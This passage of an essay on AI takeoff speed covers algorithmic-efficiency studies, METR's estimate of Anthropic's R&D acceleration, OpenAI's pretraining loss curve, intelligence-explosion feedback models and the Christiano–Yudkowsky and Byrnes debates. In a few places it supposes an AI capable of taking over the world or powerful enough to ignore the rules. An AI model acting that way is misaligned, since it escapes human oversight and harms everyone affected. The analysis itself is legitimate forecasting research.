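Hanson also conceded that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size. If the most important paper always gets a hundred citations, the second most important always gets fifty, and so on, then a field with ten advances of nearly equal size will have the same citation curve as a field with one enormous advance and nine trivial ones. He thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness before accepting it.

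There are good reasons to take the objection more seriously than he did. Papers attract citations partly because they already have many, as Wang and colleagues assumed in their formula, and this could produce similar inequality in every field regardless of how large the discoveries were. Papers are also cited more for their usefulness than for the size of the discovery. The paper on the yttrium superconductor, which reported a 140-year jump, has only about a fifth as many citations in Redner's data as Kohn and Sham's method for calculating how electrons behave. The trends that AI Impacts studied range from very smooth to very jumpy. Those trends are in technologies rather than academic fields, but they make it less surprising that lumpiness might vary between fields.

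A commenter on Overcoming Bias raised a different problem, with the first atomic bomb as an example. The bomb required many small advances, none of which alone raised the yield of a nuclear device above zero. Then the first working bomb released the equivalent of 22 kilotons of TNT. Citations shared evenly among those advances would not have predicted the jump.

Hanson suggested that patents might be more informative, because researchers can compare how patent values are distributed in different industries. But leading AI companies keep much of their research secret, so neither papers nor patents would capture all their large advances.

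### What made language models more efficient

A more direct way to measure lumpiness in AI is to rebuild old methods and compare them with new ones. Researchers usually ask how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same score.

Early work of this kind suggested steady progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It also cited Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical software, which concluded that improvements "tend to be incremental", although Grace thought her examples probably progressed faster than is typical.

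*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated a much larger gain for language models, a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The estimate came from statistics on hundreds of published models, and these couldn't easily show which inventions had produced the gain.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers, removed newer components one at a time and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Most of the components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers commonly used before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

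Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale, even with generous allowances for changes they had not tested, such as better data. So they asked whether the gain depends on scale. They wrote the gain as a function *f*(*C*), meaning that if the old method needs *C* units of computing to reach some score, the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*).

A model's error above its lowest possible value usually falls as a power of the computing used to train it. Suppose the old method's error is *aC*^(−*α*) and the new method's is *bC*^(−*β*). Setting the two errors equal gives

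*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

If *α* and *β* are equal, the new method saves the same factor at every scale. If *β* is larger, the saving grows with scale, so no single number describes it. For example, if *α* is 65 per cent of *β*, the saving grows as *C*^0.35, and using a thousand times as much computing makes the saving about 11 times as large.

Most of the changes they tested saved the same factor at every scale, but the move from LSTMs to transformers did not. It saved 7.9-fold when the models only had to reach a modest score and 29-fold when they had to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, and obtained this breakdown:

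| Change | Factor saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The resulting change in the balance between model size and training text, together with the transformer, accounted for 88 per cent of the gain.

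This is strong evidence against the idea that most of the progress in training language models came from many small advances. It also differs from Hanson's measure. A component that saves no computing can still be valuable if it stops training runs from failing, and the figures exclude the work that turned language models into useful products.

The transformer may also look like a larger single advance than it was. It combined several ideas. The central one, attention, lets a network pick out the most relevant earlier words, and researchers had been adding it to LSTM-like networks since 2014. Gundlach and colleagues compared a plain LSTM with a transformer, so they counted that earlier work as part of the transformer's improvement.

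The extrapolation is another weakness. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and at much larger scales a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the saving. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the group varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent either way. But nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and better settings might narrow the difference.

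Their total of 3,360 is also well below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data and many small inventions could explain this 6.5-fold gap. However, Gundlach and colleagues also cite a reanalysis suggesting that the older estimate is about ten times too high, in which case there may be no gap to explain.

The transformer was a large advance that did not cause a large jump. It was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 computing budgets, by the group's extrapolation, and its advantage grew with the budget. Computing budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and at that rate the latest transformers gained about 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. The same models stayed twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline would have seen steady progress in algorithms, though much of it came from one discovery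 and rising budgets.

Researchers with small budgets may therefore underestimate a discovery, since they can only measure its effect on small training runs. For runs of about 10¹⁶ calculations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than better chips brought over the same time. An idea might even make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers who tested it only on small models would then reject it.

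The study covers methods up to 2023, before reasoning models. It cites an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, but requires much more computing each time someone uses the model. That would be a third large step, smaller than the transformer but reached much faster.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple extreme case to show what dependence on scale could mean. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing used for training. Capability is then

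min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing to use the better algorithms. Raising *T* to 20 as well takes capability to 400. If capability works this way, even a large improvement in algorithms from automated research wouldn't raise it until more chips were available.

But the same work offers another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have discovered methods that work best at large scale because they were expanding their computing and looking for methods that suited larger models. If chips became scarce, they might look for methods that help smaller models and find some. We can't tell from the past decade how many such methods exist, because the companies with the most researchers had little reason to search for them.

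## When AI systems do the follow-on research

How much AI shortens the lag after a breakthrough depends on what causes the lag. In the earlier cases, nearly all the lags came from the time people needed to learn. Physicists had to hear about the new superconductors, cancer biologists had to learn to handle DNA, and laser builders had to visit someone whose laser worked. An AI system that already knows a technique can turn to a new problem at once, without the retraining a human scientist would need, and its developer can run thousands of copies of it. But AI doesn't shorten the time a crystal takes to bake, and a large training run still takes months of computer time.

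### Mathematics and computer science

AI should help most with proofs, because nobody has to order materials and a computer can check them. In October 2026, for example, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how long certain calculations must take.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of *n* places. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, respectively. Despite decades of work, nobody had lowered the exponent for 3SUM, and computer scientists had assumed that neither exponent could be lowered. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

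Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into one about networks. The network has two large groups of points and a small middle group, with links from each large group to the middle. The task is to count, for each pair on a given list, the middle points that link to both members of the pair. The usual fast method finds the count for every possible pair, including those not on the list. Claude's algorithm modifies a 1982 method to skip the operations needed only for pairs not on the list. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this kind of approach with other algebraic identities, without success.

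The two then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen the algorithm and extend it to other problems. Claude checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. This check serves much of the purpose of replication in an experimental science, and it can happen before anyone outside the project has seen the paper.

The exploitation lag for some of the improvements was close to zero because people had done the follow-on work in advance. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had been linking 3SUM and shortest paths to many other problems with "reductions", which convert a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. They had mostly used reductions to argue that the other problems must be hard too. Once 3SUM and shortest paths turned out to be slightly easier than expected, the same reductions produced faster algorithms for other problems, such as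 comparing tree-shaped data like the folded structure of RNA.

The gain is only theoretical for now. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm reduces the work by a factor of *n*^0.0008, which is about 1 per cent for a list of a million numbers. The list would need roughly 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the algorithm to halve the work.

The 2026 records for gaps between primes are easier to date. The first improvement on Stadlmann's bound took about three days. After Zhang's proof in 2013, mathematicians without AI needed only a week. AI may have shortened the lag less than it reduced the number of people needed. Polymath had many contributors, whereas Weijie Su reached a bound of 186 with the help of one model.

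Records of discovery in general are also mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a note on this in August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). Public discoveries of software flaws had accelerated sharply, and mathematical results somewhat, although mathematical results are harder to measure. Discoveries of optimisations had not accelerated dramatically, even though it is usually easy to tell whether an optimisation works. Being able to check results quickly therefore doesn't guarantee quick progress. The note predates the autumn's results and leaves out anything AI companies had found and kept to themselves.

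### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The follow-on research most relevant to takeoff speed is research on AI itself. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied AI research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's figures:

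| What METR estimated | Speed relative to the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same growth, with other reasonable methods of analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth when the analysis includes every developer's models | 1.4 times | |

If the second figure is right, Anthropic made as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as it would have made in almost two years at the old rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

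Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

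The public figures have another possible explanation. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but did show one in late 2025. Anthropic may have reached the same breakthrough later, in which case its speed-up was a case of catching up and had little to do with AI doing the research.

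Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four broad measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It used a test that allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. A new training method can therefore speed up progress on some tests but not others.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that scores from newer internal models make it hard to maintain that Anthropic made one leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks one could argue this from released models alone. The internal scores don't rule out nostalgebraist's version, in which the pace doubled once and then stayed constant. The next year or two should help to distinguish the explanations, because the pace should keep rising if better AI is speeding up research.

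### Ten times the speed, twice the progress

If AI really has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, calculated how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Her calculation treats a model's capability as the product of the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose computing doubles *c* times a year and efficiency doubles *a* times, so that the product doubles *a* + *c* times. To make the product grow twice as fast without extra computing, efficiency has to double 2*a* + *c* times a year, which is faster than before by a factor of

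2 + *c*/*a*.

The factor is 3 if efficiency and computing had been growing equally fast, and 2.5 if efficiency had been growing twice as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing for their experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing stays the same, labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times for discovery to speed up 2 to 3 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people make them faster, so she raised her estimate for today to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

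The result is sensitive to the assumption that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour. If it depended on the cube root instead, the same reasoning would give 8 to 27 times before any allowance for harder ideas. The staff reports are also weak evidence, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

By Cotra's estimate, a follow-on step that consists only of reading, thinking and programming now takes about a tenth as long at Anthropic as it did before, but overall progress is only twice as fast. Someone who judged the exploitation lag by how fast the researchers work would therefore overestimate how much it had shrunk.

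### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different measure of progress on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the company's record of log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publication would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

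Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and note the probability *p* it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a large body of text, you average the results:

log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. The table uses OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the constant probability that would produce each score.

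| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

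The factor of seven is not comparable to METR's factor of two for Anthropic because it covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later trial-and-error stage that produces reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

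The earlier rate was also unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while other methods made the models much more useful. OpenAI seems to have returned to work it had neglected, where some of the gains may have been easy. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens, which affects the score, and had used only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

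Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open models progress without any change in loss. It compares open reasoning models that had equally good base models but different release dates. Their capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. So nearly half of recent progress might depend on better pretraining, although the split could be different at the leading companies.

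In December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Neither curve shows why the loss fell, so OpenAI's acceleration is weaker evidence about automated research than METR's study is. Pachocki does expect automated research to contribute to such gains soon, and wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an avalanche as early as 2027, as they had in mathematics.

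### The feedback argument

An AI system that speeds up AI research also speeds up the arrival of its own successor. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether this could make progress accelerate even without more chips.

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a given number of chips can do with it, and let *R* be all the research effort spent on it so far. Past progress roughly fits

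*S* = *R*^*r*,

so each doubling of total research effort brings *r* doublings of software quality. A low *r* means that ideas get harder to find quickly.

Once AI does all the research, better software means more research per day. If effort per day is proportional to *S*, then

d*R*/d*t* = *kS* = *kR*^*r*,

where *k* is a constant. The equation implies that each doubling of software quality takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, the doubling time never changes. If *r* is above 1, every doubling comes sooner than the last and growth accelerates, until something outside the equation stops it. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, even with no humans involved.

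Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as good:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 82% | 2.4 years |

Eth and Davidson thought *r* was probably above 1. The most relevant data came from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated *r* at about 1.4. They concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

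Nobody has measured *r* well, and a small error in it matters a great deal here. Researchers have to estimate it from a period when the number of people, the number of chips and software quality all rose together, so it is hard to tell which caused the improvement.

### Chips, training time and tasks AI can't yet do

Eth and Davidson themselves discussed two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of models takes months to train. How much the first obstacle matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips if *σ* is high, but not at all if it is zero.

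Suppose labour and computing matter equally at the start. If labour grows by a factor of *L* while computing stays the same, the rate of discovery grows by a factor of

(½*L*^*ρ* + ½)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

With a hundred times as much labour, the result ranges from a transformation to nothing:

| Elasticity *σ* | Growth in the rate of discovery with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold |
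| 1 (the square-root case) | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the rate. The feedback would then stall for lack of chips, however high *r* was. Cotra's calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, which puts no ceiling on the rate.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that researchers could substitute for computing quite easily. A second model, which accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the best AI models do, implied that they could barely substitute at all. The two models lead to opposite forecasts, and data from four companies over ten years can't settle which is right.

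Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms can ease the shortage of chips by reducing the computing each experiment needs. If a new method halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A developer can also use a more efficient method to finish a training run sooner instead of building a stronger model. This works less well if small experiments are uninformative and researchers have to test ideas near full scale, because full-scale runs keep getting larger.

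The transformer's advantage over earlier networks grew with the computing budget. If much of the past improvement in algorithms came from running them on more chips, estimates of *r* are too high for a world in which the number of chips stays the same. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Their computing budgets don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured gain would come from larger budgets. The transformer's growing advantage over the networks of 2012 would then be irrelevant, because nobody still compares new methods with those networks. Davidson called on the companies to publish the data that would test this.

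Another obstacle is work that AI can't do yet. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 are spent on tasks AI can do ten times as fast and 20 on tasks it can't speed up. The project now takes 28 days. If AI becomes a thousand times as fast at the first set of tasks, the project still takes just over 20 days. Further gains have to come from the remaining tasks, which may be few but hard to speed up.

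AI has taken over more of those tasks each year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at first copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then began using agents that write and edit whole files. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which makes that finding weaker evidence.

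### Limits outside AI companies

Biologists may be able to use AI to think of experiments faster than laboratories can run them, so untested hypotheses would pile up. In experimental fields, AI will therefore probably reduce the time researchers take to notice a breakthrough and start working on it more than the time they take to replicate it.

The same goes for software. AI can write code quickly, but somebody still has to decide what to build, test it, fix it and persuade people to use it. It therefore matters even more which follow-on result a forecaster measures the lag to, because the lag until someone writes the code could shrink a great deal while the lag until anyone uses the product barely changes.

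### Paper counts after chatbots

AI also makes it harder to measure these lags by counting publications. Kusumegi and colleagues (*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2025) studied three large collections of preprints in physics, computer science, biology, the social sciences and other fields. They used the wording of abstracts to detect when a scientist had started writing with a language model, then compared that scientist's output with that of similar scientists. Those who adopted the tools then posted about a third more papers in one collection and over half more in the other two.

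Their method can miss careful users of AI tools, and scientists may adopt the tools when they already have several papers to finish. But even a moderate effect on output would distort publication counts as a measure of how quickly researchers take up a breakthrough. Suppose a subject has a steady 1,000 papers a year, and half of its researchers start writing 50 per cent more. The count rises to 1,250 with no new researchers or additional discoveries.

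The quality of papers has also become harder to judge. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers in more complex language were more likely to reach a journal if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. AI tools also led authors to a wider range of earlier work, including newer documents, so a new paper might get its first citations sooner than a similar one would have in 2015.

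Dividing a subject's papers by all the papers in its field, as Liang and Yu did for language research, removes growth that affects every subject equally. The correction is only partial if the people who join a new AI subject are the heaviest users of AI writing tools, which seems likely. For bandwagons since about 2023, the dates of replications and performance records are safer measures of progress than the number of papers.

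## What the lags imply for the speed and shape of takeoff

Arguments about takeoff often treat as one question how large a jump a discovery could bring, how long people take to exploit it, and whether the discoverer stays ahead. Past breakthroughs suggest that these can vary separately. The yttrium superconductor was a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and it came six months after the paper that inspired it, but from different researchers. The transformer was also a large advance, but its benefits built up over years, and although Google researchers invented it, OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The United States made an even larger jump with the atomic bomb, and no other country had one for four years.

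Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, similarly distinguished the sudden emergence of general AI from an explosive aftermath. General AI could arrive in small steps and then improve very fast, or arrive suddenly and take decades to change much.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says it has seen no convincing argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to jump far ahead of its trend. It considers large jumps extremely rare in general; its own sample contained many because it had looked for them. The group still treats the question as open because many people who have thought hard about it disagree.

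### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano set out the best-known argument for gradual progress, which rests on competition, in a 2018 essay and defended it in an online exchange three years later (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised $5 billion to train a weaker AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The weaker system therefore comes first unless every investor missed the opportunity.

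This requires many well-funded groups that know roughly where to look. Christiano expects companies to be spending so much on AI research by then that cheap, large improvements will be hard to find. He accepts that jumps happen where few people have tried. He thinks AlphaGo succeeded because a large company took on a problem where individual programmers had been setting the records, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress.

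He applies the same reasoning to AI that does AI research. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress a year and AI contributes an eighth of a unit, doubling annually. Total progress in successive years is then 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units, accelerating without a sudden jump. AI matches the human contribution in the fourth year, when progress is twice as fast as it would be with people alone.

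Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts lists this test alongside Bostrom's definitions.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful technology has precursors but denies that the precursors have most of the technology's effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not planes that flew 80 per cent slower. An hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining chain reaction, it was almost ready but useless as a source of power.

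A small change in the reactor's design can have a huge effect. If each neutron leads to an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation, one neutron becomes *kⁿ* after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, almost nothing is left if *k* is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 neutrons if *k* is 1.001. Self-improving AI could have a similar threshold, and the feedback formula from Eth and Davidson has one at *r* = 1.

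However, Enrico Fermi's team predicted when the reaction in that reactor would sustain itself by measuring how neutron multiplication rose as they added material. A reactor with an outside source of neutrons multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. In AI, human researchers are like the outside source. If their tools were close to such a threshold, the tools should already be multiplying what the researchers achieve.

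Yudkowsky's second objection is that investors often don't know where to look. In 2015 companies were spending billions on better software, but no other medium-sized team was trying to build something like AlphaGo. He thinks important advances often come from a neglected area of a large field. If the path to powerful AI starts in such an area, somebody could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else has spent a hundred million.

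He also doubts that weaker systems would be allowed to transform the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. World output might therefore look normal until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

They also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build reactors, so Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in design can bring a huge gain in general ability. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build reactors, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Ngo set out to criticise this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

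Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a forecast that would settle their disagreement. Christiano suggested that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, might soon earn up to $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Starting from $10 million in 2021, Christiano's forecast reaches $320 million in 2026. AI coding tools now earn billions, so his forecast was much too low. But the revenue grew over several years and went to several competing companies, which is closer to his general picture than to sudden success by a prototype nobody had heard of. This outcome is a poor test of Yudkowsky's view, which allowed for almost any result.

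### Continuous progress can still be fast

A takeoff without jumps can still leave little time. Scott Alexander's post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* notes that Tom Davidson dislikes the usual labels partly because a "slow" takeoff can be fast. Early AI tools speed up research slightly and later ones speed it up many times, so even in a smooth takeoff, the last stages take much less time than the first.

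The effect on the economy can look more abrupt than the technology behind it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 per cent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent:

| Year | AI part | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
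| 1 | 10 | 102 | 112 | 12% |
| 2 | 100 | 105 | 205 | 83% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 108 | 1,108 | 440% |

The AI part grows at a constant rate. But the first one-year doubling of total output begins early in the second year, when output is only about a quarter higher than it was four years earlier. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is not slow, even though the underlying technology progressed smoothly.

### Byrnes's thirty person-years

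Christiano's argument is weakest if the decisive advance comes from a line of research that hardly anyone is funding. Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case for this. He expects superintelligence to come from a different paradigm that learns more like the human brain, and he doesn't believe large language models will ever reach it. By superintelligence, he means the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every subject.

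Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that this paradigm will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, implies millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects the transition to take two years at most. At the short end, a single training run might be enough.

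His estimate leaves out most of the work, because it counts only the time after the paradigm can first do something impressive that language models can't. He agrees that getting that far will be hard. Until then, he expects the paradigm to have some enthusiasts and perhaps a few specialised uses, while most AI researchers ignore it.

He has several reasons for thinking that the remaining step is small:

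- The human cortex looks like one fairly uniform learning system, repeated many times. With the same basic brain, people have invented farming, science and rockets, so an AI with an equally general design would not need a separate research programme for each skill.
- Language models became useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from becoming useful, so developers would have to solve those problems before anyone was impressed.
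- Once it worked, developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it. They could also draw on about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.
- It would need very little computing. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level ability, and that developers with somewhat better hardware could do it in a couple of weeks.

Automated AI research plays only a small part in Byrnes's account. In terms of Bostrom's formula, he expects low recalcitrance, while people who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually expect enormous optimisation power. AI that can do excellent research would arrive near the end of the transition he describes and shorten what was left of it.

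The evidence for a simple core is indirect. The brain shows that some physical system can learn this way, but not that researchers would find the last steps easy. Byrnes calls these numbers guesses, and he adds "who knows" to his estimate that the paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

### Two replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under Byrnes's post. His argument also doesn't assume that language models will be enough without a new paradigm. His main objection is that a weaker version of the new paradigm would exist first, and that developers would combine it with language models to get some benefit early.

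He also doubts that a simple idea takes little work to develop. The core of today's language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet researchers spent years turning it into the current systems. He expects the first powerful version to be inefficient, so somebody would use a large data centre to train a system able to do much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

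Suppose the first useful version needs a thousand times as much computing as the brain does. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor of three each year, closing the gap takes 6.3 years. At a factor of ten a year, it takes three years. Byrnes's account holds only if the gap is much smaller or the rate much faster.

Greenblatt reads the evidence from Go differently too. He measures progress in standard deviations of human skill, and estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four of them for each tenfold increase in computing. Going from a skilled human to far beyond the best one, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI systems that are matching top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times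 as much computing.

Byrnes responded that adding imitation to a brain-like system would probably hinder it. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were fairly good, but a new approach soon overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies language models will be doing a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrives, which is a very different world from one in which a small group surprises everybody. He expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

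Scott Alexander's reply starts from the opposite concern. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) is aimed at people who think that needing a new paradigm puts general AI comfortably far away. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about as long again. The chance of waiting more than *t* years is

*a* / (*a* + *t*).

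Transformers are nine years old, so a rule of thumb based on an idea's age gives an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the rule gives a one-in-four chance within about five years. Each estimate relies on this rule and a single date, so they show only that a new paradigm might come soon.

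ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up their models. Now that they have done so, they could give a promising new idea enormous amounts of computing almost at once. Alexander thinks they won't do this while language models keep improving, but that if progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying alternatives they already had, then continue from the same level at about the same rate.

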